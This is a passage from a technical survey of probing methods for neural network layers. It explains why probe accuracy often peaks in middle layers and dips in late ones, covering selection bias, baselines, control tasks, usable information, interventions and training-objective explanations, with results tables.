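In the earlier example of 12 equally good layers, picking the highest score overstated accuracy by 1.6 standard errors. With 32 layers, this bias grows to about two standard errors. If all 32 have a true accuracy of 85% and the test set has 500 examples, one standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500), or 1.6 points, and the best layer would score 3.3 points above its true accuracy on average.

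Because the layers share test examples, their errors may be correlated. If the correlation between any two layers' errors is ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which reduces it to 1.5 points at ρ = 0.8 and 1.0 point at ρ = 0.9. Even these smaller biases are comparable to some of the reported gaps between the best layer and the last.

Shuffling the labels measures the bias directly because it breaks any link between labels and texts. Any advantage the best layer still has must come from chance and selection. Kazei did this for probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly, and recorded how far the best layer beat a classifier that saw only the question. The average advantage was 0.6 points, and 5% of shuffles gave more than 1.3. Kazei therefore does not count margins of around 1 point as evidence, including the 0.94-point margin for Llama 3.2 3B.

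Another way to avoid the bias is to choose the layer without looking at its probe score. Batra and colleagues designed a formula that picks a layer from the shape of its unlabelled vectors, weighted slightly toward layers about four-fifths of the way up. Across their 383 encoder cases, the chosen layer beat the last one by an average of 1.2 points (95% interval 0.85 to 1.54), while the highest-scoring layer beat the last one by 3.0. At least 1.2 points of that 3.0-point gap therefore seem real, unless Batra and colleagues tuned the formula on the same results. The other 1.8 points mix selection bias with real gains that the formula missed.

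Jiang notes that once several layers reach the ceiling, the "best" one also depends on the tie-breaking rule. Many software functions return the first of the tied layers and would report an early peak, while Batra and colleagues' formula returns the last.

### What the prompt alone predicts

A probe may also succeed because the label is easy to predict from the input. Jiang trained small models to track how deeply nested each position is in a string of brackets. In the transformer, the probe was perfect from the first layer. But nesting depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so a simple counting rule would be perfect too.

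Kazei built this comparison into the main experiment, which gave 784 factual questions to Qwen3 1.7B, a 28-layer model. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused 147. The probes read the final prompt token, before the model had written anything, at 29 depths including the embedding. Kazei used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other four.

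The baselines were four classifiers that did not use the model's internal state. The first used the words and word pairs in the question. The second used simple features such as the question's length, any year it mentioned and the number of capitalised words. The third added the subject area, and the fourth also added a human label for the question's expected difficulty. The table compares the probe with the strongest baseline for each target. Its last column lists the layers whose accuracy was within one standard deviation (across the five parts) of the peak. Accuracies are in per cent.

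| Target | Examples | Most common class | Best prompt-only baseline | Probe at its peak | Peak layer | Layers within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 784 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 18 | 10–28 |
| Correct, older facts only | 296 | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 18 | 9–28 |
| Correct, obscure older facts only | 153 | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 7 | 1–28 |
| Fact is newer than the model's training data | 784 | 62.2 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 13 | 10–20 |
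| Refusal or wrong answer | 549 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | 28 | 16–28 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, newer facts only | 393 | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 | 28 | 20–28 |

The probe's score for correctness peaks at layer 18, in the middle of the network, but the last layer is within one standard deviation of that peak, so the data do not establish a late-layer dip. For obscure facts, all 28 layers are within one standard deviation of the peak at layer 7, so that peak is not evidence of an effect of depth. One standard deviation is a loose criterion, and a question-by-question comparison of two layers might detect a smaller difference.

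Performance clearly falls for only one target, whether the fact is newer than the training data. Layers 21 to 28 are all outside its range. Most of the newer questions mention a year, so the baseline reaches 95.2% without using the model. A late-layer dip can therefore be real even when the property is mostly a feature of the text.

A prompt-only baseline has the same score at every layer, so it cannot move a peak, but it shows how much of the curve might reflect the model's own processing. The probe for correct answers beats guessing the most common class by 12.4 points but the best baseline by only 2.4, and for obscure facts it is 2.5 points worse than the baseline. Kazei treats these differences from the baseline as within the noise. The probe that distinguishes refusals from wrong answers beats the baseline by 7.4 points, or 9.6 for newer facts alone, which is about four times the variation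 between the five parts.

The refusal probe also does well on both classes. It finds 122 of the 147 refusals and wrongly flags 33 of the 402 wrong answers, which gives a recall of 83%, a precision of 79% and an F1 of 0.81. Its balanced accuracy is 0.874 and its AUROC is 0.944. Performance peaks in the last layer because nearly all the refusals begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff" or something similar. Predicting the label is therefore close to predicting the model's next word, which the last layer feeds into.

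Three details weaken the contrast between correctness and refusal. First, the refusal peak is at the last layer, layer 28, in Llama 3.2 3B but at layer 19 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. Second, the probes' leads over the word-based classifier depend on which model grades the answers. When Qwen3 graded its own answers, the refusal probe led by 7.7 points and the correctness probe by 6.0. When Kazei used grades from a stricter model with web search, the leads were 3.9 and 9.8. Third, many questions came from shared templates, so near-duplicates could appear in both training and test data. Kazei expects this to help the baselines at least as much as the probe, but did not test it.

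The result for correctness also depends on the model. On balanced samples from two public question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe beat the best baseline by 4.4 and 9.6 points in Qwen3 1.7B, and by 24.9 and 21.3 points in Llama 3.2 3B. From the Qwen3 results alone, one might have concluded that correctness probes mostly use information about the question.

Without such a baseline, a single accuracy is hard to interpret. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports that a probe on Llama 3.3 70B predicted with 87% accuracy which of two ways the model would respond to a prompt. That would be impressive if the prompt's wording gave few clues to the response, but not if the wording alone allowed 85% accuracy. An intervention provides stronger evidence, because adding the probe's direction to the model's state raised the rate of the behaviour from 0% to 86%, while a random direction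 of the same length had no effect.

### Control tasks

Shuffling labels across examples shows what a probe scores when there is nothing to learn. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a different test, the control task, which shows how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be class 3. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its class. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

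Unlike a prompt-only baseline, a control task gives a different score at each layer, so subtracting that score can move the peak. Suppose a part-of-speech probe scores 97% at one layer and 96% at a later one, while the control probe scores 75% and 65%. Accuracy falls by one point, but selectivity rises from 22 to 31 points. Hewitt and Liang found this pattern in ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. Part-of-speech accuracy was slightly higher in ELMo's first layer, but selectivity was much higher in its second.

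Word identity is usually easiest to read in the early layers, so subtracting the control score tends to move a peak to a later layer. The subtraction helps show whether the probe has learned grammar or a list of words, but it can mislead an experimenter who wants to know where grammar is readable, because it lowers the score of a layer that represents word identity as well as grammar. Control tasks also need units, such as words, that appear in both the training and test data. Whole reviews do not, so a sentiment experiment would have to assign its random labels to something that does, such as the film under review.

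## Information that is present but no longer linearly readable

Some late-layer dips in probe performance remain after an experimenter has checked the pooling, the scaling and the choice of layer. The layer curve alone can't show whether the model has discarded the property or only made it harder to read.

### The data-processing inequality

The mutual information I(A; B) is the average number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. For a yes-or-no label, it is at most one bit. Let Sₗ stand for the token vectors at all positions after layer l. The model computes Sₗ₊₁ from Sₗ alone, so the data-processing inequality applies:

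I(label; Sₗ₊₁) ≤ I(label; Sₗ)

No later layer can hold more information about the label than an earlier one. This seemed to conflict with Alain and Bengio's finding that probe performance rose with depth. They explained the apparent conflict by comparing a picture of a lion with the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the picture would help a person recognize the lion in time to escape.

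The inequality covers the full set of vectors, but a probe usually reads only one. A single token's vector in layer l + 1 depends on many positions in layer l, so it can gain information through attention. A pooled vector can gain information too. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same mean embedding because averaging ignores order. Once attention has mixed the tokens, the two means can differ, and a probe can learn which noun is the subject.

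In theory, the final vector at a language model's last position keeps all the information in the prompt, including what other positions hold. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely give different vectors there. Their proof assumes smooth activation functions, exact arithmetic and random initial weights, and shows that gradient descent preserves the property. They also made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector. Since the vector identifies the prompt, it also identifies any label that the prompt determines.

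Rounding can break this guarantee, and a vector that identifies a prompt may still be very hard to decode. Nikolaou and colleagues can recover the exact text from a layer's vectors at every position by trying vocabulary tokens one position at a time. They left efficient recovery from only the last vector to future work.

Rizwan and colleagues trained token-identity probes whose performance fell to a low in the middle of the network and then partly recovered. This seems to show information becoming hard to read without disappearing. In a model whose attention runs only backwards, earlier positions receive no information about the current token, so they can't restore its identity after a loss. They can only supply context from which a probe could predict it. Unless such predictions explain the recovery, the identity remained in the vector throughout.

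### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure that can capture this change. It depends on a family V of permitted classifiers, such as all logistic probes. The remaining uncertainty about a label Y, given a vector X, is

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | X) that any classifier f in V achieves

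and the usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest value for classifiers in V that ignore X. The average in the first line is the cross-entropy, so a probe's cross-entropy on test data gives an estimate of the usable information in bits.

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information and can't increase from one full set of states to the next, but it can increase if V is a smaller family. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Decrypting it adds no mutual information, because unlimited computation could have recovered the text anyway, but it makes the content usable to someone who can't break the code. Encrypting it again would make the content unusable to that person.

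### An example with three numbers

Suppose a and b are each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely, and the label is their product ab. An example is positive when a and b match. Three successive layers hold

(a, b, 0) → (a, b, ab) → (a, b, 0)

The second layer writes the product ab into an empty dimension, and the third cancels it by adding −ab. Both a and b stay in place throughout and determine the label.

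A linear probe on (a, b, 0) computes w₁a + w₂b + c. To classify every case correctly, this score must be positive at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Adding those two scores gives 2c, so c must be positive. The score must also be negative at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Those two scores also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No linear probe can meet both conditions, and the best one gets three of the four cases right.

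| | (a, b, 0) | (a, b, ab) | (a, b, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the label | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information usable by a logistic probe | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Best accuracy of a linear rule | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Best accuracy of a small neural network | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The network needs only two hidden units, because ab = |a + b| − 1 and two units can compute the absolute value. The logistic probe does worse than the best linear rule because, by symmetry, its cross-entropy is lowest when all its weights are zero and it gives every example a probability of 50%.

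Precision and recall can mislead here. The rule "positive if a + b > 1" flags only (1, 1), so it has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The rule "positive if a − b < 1" flags everything except (1, −1), so it has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.80. Both are 75% accurate. A reader might conclude from the first rule's scores alone that the layer had lost half of the positives, or from the second's alone that it confused some negatives with positives. The layer has lost nothing, and the errors occur because each rule's boundary is a straight line.

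A real model might make a similar change in its late layers, where its vectors have to serve next-token prediction.

### Simple probes or strong ones

A nonlinear probe gives the right answer in this example, but a strong enough probe might do equally well at every layer and produce a flat curve. Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, argue for limiting probe capacity, because an expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information. On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and learned random word labels, which it could only memorise, with 71.2%. Adding one hidden layer raised part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points, to 97.3%, and random-label accuracy by 21.6 points, to 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang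 don't insist on linear probes for every task, though. In finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, a probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9%, against 89.0% for the simplest probe.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the strongest probe available. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, for which any probe supplies a lower bound:

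I(label; vector) ≥ H(label) − the probe's cross-entropy

H(label) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector. A better probe has a lower cross-entropy and gives a tighter bound, so on this view weakening a probe only makes the estimate worse. On the same view, probes should not be penalised for memorisation, since learning words is part of learning a language.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, by their own argument, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, provided every sentence gets its own set of vectors. A perfect probe would then reveal facts about language but nothing about BERT. They conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information.

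Their experiments also show how far real probes are from perfect. They trained 50 neural networks for each estimate and kept the best. For parts of speech, BERT's vectors gave a higher estimate than context-free word vectors in only five of 11 languages. In Turkish, the estimate was lower by 4.2% of the total uncertainty. The true value cannot be lower, because BERT's vectors also identify the word. The networks had too little data to find all the information in the vectors.

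In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accept the data processing inequality but conclude that mutual information is the wrong quantity to measure. They estimate usable information instead, and treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the model stores the property.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs by counting the bits required to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without a model, and both sides train a probe on it. They use that probe to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until all the labels are sent. The total is small when a probe can learn the labels accurately from few examples.

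On ELMo's context-free embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random word labels (96.3%) than on parts of speech (93.7%), but the random labels took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. Code length also separated the first and second contextual layers more reliably than accuracy did. Which layer had the higher accuracy changed with the random seed, but the first consistently needed fewer bits, 96 kilobits against 115 in the main experiment. The experimenter still has to choose a type of probe, but Voita and Titov found that code length depended much less on the probe's settings than accuracy did.

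Much of the dispute disappears once the experimenter says what the curve should measure. A linear probe is the right test of whether a property is linearly accessible at one layer and not at another. To show that a layer has lost the property, the experimenter needs the strongest probe the data can support, along with a control for memorisation.

### Nonlinear probes on late layers

Few studies have compared linear and nonlinear probes specifically to explain a late-layer dip, and the available results are mixed. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) made the comparison at 19 layers of four audio-language models, for information about how someone speaks rather than what they say. The nonlinear probe's accuracy minus the linear probe's ranged from −4.1 to +0.4 points and averaged −1.0. The nonlinear probe, a neural network, can closely imitate a linear one, so its lower scores probably reflect overfitting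 or poor training. The result is evidence against an easily learned nonlinear code, but a more complex one could still exist.

*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. At the last layer, using a neural network to read spatial relations from the end-of-text token raised the score only from 0.066 to 0.086. A linear probe on word counts scored 0.359. The paper concludes that this token has lost the relation. Other positions could still hold it, because the data-processing inequality doesn't apply to a single token.

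There is some evidence on the other side. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested 72 combinations of model and task. In 61 of them, applying the model's own unembedding matrix to an intermediate state recovered the answer. A rescaled version of that method recovered one more, a neural network recovered another five, and no method recovered the remaining five. Two of the network's successes, both on the first letter of a word, peaked at layer 38 of 42 and at layer 32 of 32. The linear methods were not freely trained probes, so an ordinary linear probe might have recovered some of the five that needed the network.

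The same study shows why the control matters. For object colours, the correct answer was among the network's top ten predictions 82% to 88% of the time, but with control labels it was among them 88% to 99% of the time.

### What each layer adds

A layer curve peaks where the probe can read the most information, which may be well after the layer that contributed most of it. A drop in later layers may also come from changes to only part of what the probe was reading.

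Hewitt and colleagues separate what context adds from what the word alone reveals. They give a probe each word's embedding together with its vector at a later layer, then subtract the score from the embedding alone. A layer's score therefore doesn't fall when the layer drops information the embedding already contained. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer encoder, ordinary probes showed part-of-speech information declining in the later layers, but the part that was not in the embedding persisted much deeper. This suggests that much of the decline came from fading word identity. The adjustment made no difference for sentiment and named entities, so fading word identity doesn't explain a late dip in sentiment scores. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in newer language models, word identity became less accessible in later layers, while inflection, such as plural endings, stayed readable throughout.

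Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models*, compare each layer with the one just before it:

gain at layer l = accuracy from layers l and l − 1 together − accuracy from layer l − 1

They trained small nonlinear probes on seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language. Two tasks were to identify a word's part of speech, one for words in their most frequent role and one for words in a less frequent role. The other two were to find a word's grammatical parent (the word it depends on) and its grandparent. The table shows averages across the seven models.

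| Task | Layer with highest accuracy | Layer with largest gain | Share of all gains from layers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, frequent role | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Part of speech, less frequent role | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Grammatical parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grammatical grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

Accuracy usually peaked near the middle, but most of the gains came in the first three layers. The peak was only the point where small improvements stopped outweighing losses, so it is poor evidence that the middle layers compute grammatical structure.

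The results varied widely between models. For words in a less frequent role, accuracy peaked anywhere from layer 4 to layer 11. The measure does not detect losses. A gain can mean that a position has received new context or that existing information has become easier to read. To study losses, Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest reversing the comparison. For a late-layer dip, this would mean subtracting the later layer's accuracy from the accuracy of the two layers together.

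### Readable does not mean used

In the three-number example, a probe can read ab at the second layer whether or not the model uses it. The third layer might use the product before cancelling it, or it might only cancel it. An experimenter has to change the model's state and watch its output to find out which happens.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that the best-fitting probe can find a direction with almost no effect on the model. They trained linear probes to predict people's birth years from layer 8 of Llama 2 7B. These were regression probes, which predict a number instead of a class. Along each independent direction of variation in the activations, such a probe has the weight

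w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, a direction that barely varies can get an enormous weight from a tiny, accidental covariance.

To test a direction, Emneby and colleagues replaced the component of one person's state along that direction with the component from someone born in another decade. If the model uses the direction, its predicted decade should move towards the second person's. They compared the probes with a direction trained to produce this shift.

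| Direction | Error in reading birth year | Error after intervention | Variance along direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 |
| Probe with a penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Leaving the state alone would give an error of 13.7. The unpenalised probe read the birth year best, but its direction had almost no influence on the answer. The other two directions show that the model does use birth-year information at this layer, so the probe is at fault.

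Testing on new data revealed the problem in Llama, where the unpenalised probe's reading error rose to 0.38, above the penalised probe's 0.28. The same test did not reveal it in a small transformer trained on an artificial prediction task, where the unpenalised probe was still about ten times more accurate than the penalised one, but intervening with it had almost no effect. The study covers one large model and only regression probes, so it doesn't establish how often logistic probes fail in this way. Emneby and colleagues also chose the penalty using intervention results, and a probe's accuracy alone could not have identified that penalty.

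A direction can also be influential in a model but distinguish tasks poorly. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), the most influential direction at layer 8 of Qwen3-VL 8B distinguished two tasks with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%.

The layer where a probe is most accurate can differ from the layer where the information most affects the model's output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied vision transformers trained to count objects. In the middle layers, the tokens covering the objects strongly affected the answer, although a linear probe read the count from them poorly. In the final layer, the probe read the count accurately from those tokens, but changing them had no effect. Jiang found a similar pattern in a 12-layer Pythia model trained to track bracket depth.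 Probe accuracy peaked at the last layer, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage four layers earlier.

A deletion that does no damage is also weak evidence that the model ignores the property. If a state contains two copies of a label, (y, y), deleting the first leaves the second for the model to use. Jiang refitted probes after deleting one direction, and in 58 of 60 runs on small models the new probe scored within 0.02 of the original. The pretrained Mamba model lost only 0.02% of its accuracy when Jiang deleted one direction, but deleting up to 256 directions removed 89% of its above-chance accuracy. Deleting the same number of random directions removed about 1%.

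## The explanation from the training objective

The most common explanation for the late-layer dip is that a language model's last layers specialise in predicting the next token. The argument has four steps:

1. Training scores the model only on its next-token predictions, which it computes from the last layer's vectors.
2. The closer a layer is to the end, the less its output can affect anything except the next token at the same position.
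3. The property that the probe predicts often has little bearing on that token.
4. The late layers therefore overwrite the property, or shrink it relative to the rest of the vector, and the probe's score falls.

The claim about position follows from the architecture. Attention can copy a middle layer's vector for the word "dreadful" to later positions, where it may help to predict words several sentences later. Nothing copies the last layer's vector, which the model uses only to predict one token.

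The claim that late layers overwrite or shrink the property is less certain. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a property that is no longer useful stays there unless later layers learn to remove or obscure it. They may learn to do so because of the unembedding matrix, which in Llama 3 8B turns the 4,096 numbers in the final vector into about 128,000 token scores. If the matrix's columns are linearly independent, a change to the final vector in any direction changes some of those scores. This affects the token probabilities unless it adds the same amount to every score, which softmax ignores. A leftover sentiment signal would therefore raise some tokens' probabilities and lower others', and training could reduce the loss by removing it. But a signal along a direction that barely changes the scores could remain in the last layer with almost no effect on the loss.

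### Comparing training objectives

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) varied the training objective and held nearly everything else constant. They trained six-layer transformers on the same sentences, from the same starting weights, each on one objective: predicting the next token, filling in masked tokens, or translating. For translation, they studied the encoder, the half of the model that processes the source sentence.

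At each layer, they collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted them into 10,000 clusters. They then estimated the mutual information between a vector's cluster and either the token at that position or the token the model had to predict.

| Objective | Information about the input token | Information about the token to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | Falls with depth | Rises with depth |
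| Masked token | Falls, then recovers in the top two layers | Rises with depth |
| Translation (encoder) | Falls much less | The encoder predicts no token itself |

Voita and colleagues also checked whether vectors that lay close together belonged to words with the same grammatical role. They described the role with a CCG supertag, which records what a word combines with on its left and right. In the next-token model, the left part of the tag became more important through the lower layers and then less important. As it declined, the right part, which concerns words still to come, became more important. So information about the past peaked partway up the network, as the argument predicts.

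This is good evidence that the objective shapes what each layer represents. The results held for two language pairs, several dataset sizes and different starting weights, and changing the objective altered the representations far more than changing the starting weights did. But the evidence comes from clusters and nearest neighbours, not probes. Both reflect whatever dominates the distances between vectors, while a linear probe can often detect a property that contributes little to those distances.

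Voita and colleagues cite one comparison that did use probes. In that 2018 study, Terra Blevins and colleagues trained probes on recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, to label the phrase that each word belongs to. In a language model, the probes' score rose up to a certain layer and then fell, while in a translation encoder it kept rising to the top layer. The training objective can explain the difference, because a translation encoder passes the output of its top layer to a decoder that needs information about the whole source sentence.

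The pattern then appeared in image models too. Image GPT (Mark Chen and colleagues, 2020) generates a picture one pixel at a time. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) lists it and AIM, another next-step predictor, among the image models whose intermediate layers are best for classification.

### What the late layers do

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models. Changing the middle layers did little damage to the models' predictions, but deleting the first layer did severe damage. In Pythia, swapping the last two layers did similar damage. Based on these and other measurements, they propose that inference happens in four stages with blurred boundaries.

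| Stage | Where | What the layers do |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | First layers | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Build features from the context |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn features into candidate next tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Remove features and candidates that add noise |

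Part of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's own unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer, as if that layer were the last. The resulting predictions came little closer to the model's final prediction in the first half of the network, then began to converge on it around the middle. Lad and colleagues also start to find "prediction neurons", which raise the scores of particular tokens, around the middle. These neurons are most numerous about 85% of the way through the network. In the last few layers, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber them.

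These stages would produce a probe curve that rises to the middle and dips near the end, but the evidence that the last layers delete features is indirect. Lad and colleagues identified suppression neurons by their effect on token scores, not on features such as sentiment. They suggest that the neurons may delete earlier features, rule out invalid tokens or adjust the model's confidence. Of these, only deleting features would directly lower a sentiment probe's score. In some Pythia models, the prediction became less certain in the final layers, which looks more like adjusting confidence. Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative, and they rely on earlier studies for the rise in probe accuracy during feature engineering.

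They also found that feedforward modules write larger vectors in deeper layers, and the largest in the final layers. A sentiment signal of constant size would then make up a smaller share of the residual stream. This alone wouldn't lower the score of a well-fitted probe, which can use larger weights. The score falls if the added vectors also vary along the directions the probe uses and the probe can't cancel that variation using other dimensions.

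Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) argue in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that later layers mainly refine next-token probabilities and do little new computation. They also describe a shift around the middle of the network, from computing information for future tokens to computing the current prediction. If so, a property that is useful only for later words becomes much less useful well before the last layer, which could help explain why some probe curves start falling soon after the midpoint. However, refining a prediction needn't erase other information, so the finding is better evidence that late layers specialise than that they remove such information.

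### Probes and answers on the same questions

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe at each layer on ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They also used the logit lens to get the model's own answers at each layer. Probe performance peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the layers, then declined. In the larger models, the accuracy of the models' own answers stayed almost flat until about 40% to 60% of the way through, then rose sharply towards the end.

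Next-token prediction on ordinary text also improved with depth. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity (the exponential of the average cross-entropy, so lower is better) fell from more than 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the last one. Predictions therefore improved over the same late layers in which the probes got worse, so the dip probably doesn't reflect a general loss of quality.

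However, the contrast between the two curves comes partly from the methods. The logit lens applies one matrix, fitted to the last layer, at every depth, so it can miss an answer that a middle layer represents along other directions, whereas each probe has its own weights. The tuned lens would allow a fairer comparison because it fits a separate translation from each layer into the last layer's coordinates. The fall in the probe's score is more informative than the logit lens curve because it does not depend on the logit lens.

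That fall is also a slight problem for the argument. The model is supposed to produce the right answer, so one might expect the answer to stay readable in the last layer. But the software used to score the models evaluates multiple-choice answers using the probability the model assigns to each option's text. That calculation can use predictions at many positions, so no single vector has to indicate which option is correct, although the probe has to read this from one vector. Batra and colleagues found almost flat probe curves on ARC and similar questions, but in much smaller decoders.

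Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also ran 32 text-embedding tasks on a wider range of decoders than Skean and colleagues. Performance again peaked between 25% and 75% of the model's depth, where it was 10% to 20% higher than in the early and late layers. They agree that the late layers specialise in generation, but explain the quality of the middle layers partly through massive activations and the compression they cause.

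### Fine-tuning on the probed labels

The most direct evidence is that the dip disappears when researchers fine-tune a vision model (train it further) on the labels the probe predicts. *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) showed this by probing an 86-million-parameter vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet photographs, before and after fine-tuning. In the frozen model, the deeper layers did worse on the less familiar images. These probes read the CLS token, which tends to favour late layers in text encoders, so mean pooling did not cause the earlier peaks.

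In their later, larger study, Odonnat and colleagues report the comparison for four datasets, along with the frozen model's accuracy at its best combination of layer and module. The last column shows the fine-tuned model's own accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Frozen, last layer | Frozen, best layer and module | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 98.3 | 98.6 | 99.2 |
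| CIFAR-10 | 91.4 | 92.2 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered contrast | 82.2 | 84.2 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-10 with speckle noise | 60.1 | 70.6 | 89.6 |

On the noisy images, probing at a better location gains 10.5 points, while fine-tuning gains 29.5. A linear probe therefore could not have achieved most of the fine-tuning improvement anywhere in the frozen model. The late layers had lost some useful information, but the network had also never learned to handle noise well.

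Fine-tuning changes both the images the network has seen and the labels it has learned, so the before-and-after comparison can't show which change removes the dip. The frozen results help separate the two. Both altered versions of CIFAR-10 have the same ten classes and the same number of training images, yet the gain from probing elsewhere is 2.0 points on one and 10.5 on the other. A mismatch between the probed labels and the training labels cannot explain that difference, because the mismatch is the same for both. How unfamiliar the images are, or at least how badly they are degraded, must also matter.

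In the earlier paper, Odonnat and colleagues call distribution shift, the difference between the pretraining data and the probe's data, the primary cause of the decline in deeper layers. They are more cautious in their later study and describe its wider findings as observational. Across 18 datasets and 15 vision models, the gain from choosing the best layer and module rose with the difficulty of the dataset, with a rank correlation of 0.87. But they measured difficulty by the last layer's error rate, and a high error rate leaves more room for improvement. In the 307-million-parameter supervised model, choosing the best layer and module added 5.4 points on Flowers102, an easy dataset, and 4.1 on Quickdraw, a hard one. Those gains removed about 53% of the errors on Flowers102 but only about 7% on Quickdraw.

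Odonnat and colleagues used five kinds of corruption and measured a shift towards earlier layers under heavier corruption. This shift is better evidence, because extra room for improvement doesn't by itself favour an earlier layer.

They also compared four families of models. Choosing the best location removed 15.7% of errors in the supervised models, 12.1% in DINOv2, 10.8% in AIMv2 and 7.6% in DINOv3. The gains were smaller in families pretrained on more image data, but the families differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that more data causes the smaller gains. AIMv2 is the only family trained to predict the next piece of its data, and its gain falls between those of the two DINO families, which is evidence against the idea that next-step prediction is uniquely harmful to the last layers.

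Distribution shift is harder to apply to text. A language model has probably seen many film reviews during pretraining, so unfamiliar input is unlikely to explain why sentiment probes score lower in the late layers. The mismatch between classifying sentiment and predicting the next token is a more plausible explanation. For rarer languages and specialised documents, both could contribute.

### The tunnel effect

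Masarczyk and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Tunnel Effect* that sufficiently large networks divide into two groups of layers. The earlier group, the extractor, builds representations in which a linear classifier can separate the training classes. The later group, the tunnel, compresses those representations and makes the network generalise less well to data outside its training distribution. The division appears early in training and persists.

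Once the classes are separable, a network can still reduce its loss by making its predictions more confident. It can do this by pulling examples of the same class together and pushing different classes apart. Differences within a class then shrink because they don't help predict the label, but a probe for a new task may need them.

Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and one dimension at the end of the extractor represents coat colour. Its value is +1 for dark coats and −1 for light ones, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so a probe identifies the colour with 98% accuracy. A tunnel layer then divides this value by five and adds unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. The signal is now ±0.2 and the total noise about 0.51, so the colour probe's accuracy falls to 65%, though a probe for species could remain as accurate as before.

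In a language model, the next token serves as the class. Two reviews that continue with the same word belong to the same class at that position, even if one is positive and the other negative, so sentiment varies within the class. A model that compressed within-class differences in its last layers would lose information about sentiment there while its predictions improved.

The analogy is limited because, as Odonnat and colleagues point out, research on the tunnel effect and similar kinds of compression mostly concerns networks trained for one task. A language model has to distinguish more than 100,000 possible next tokens and often has to spread probability over many of them, so it can discard much less information than a network that separates cats from dogs. Its middle layers must also keep information for later positions. Any tunnel in a language model should therefore be short and near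 the end. Compression in language models is often strongest in the middle layers, where many probes do well, so compression by itself can't explain lower probe scores.

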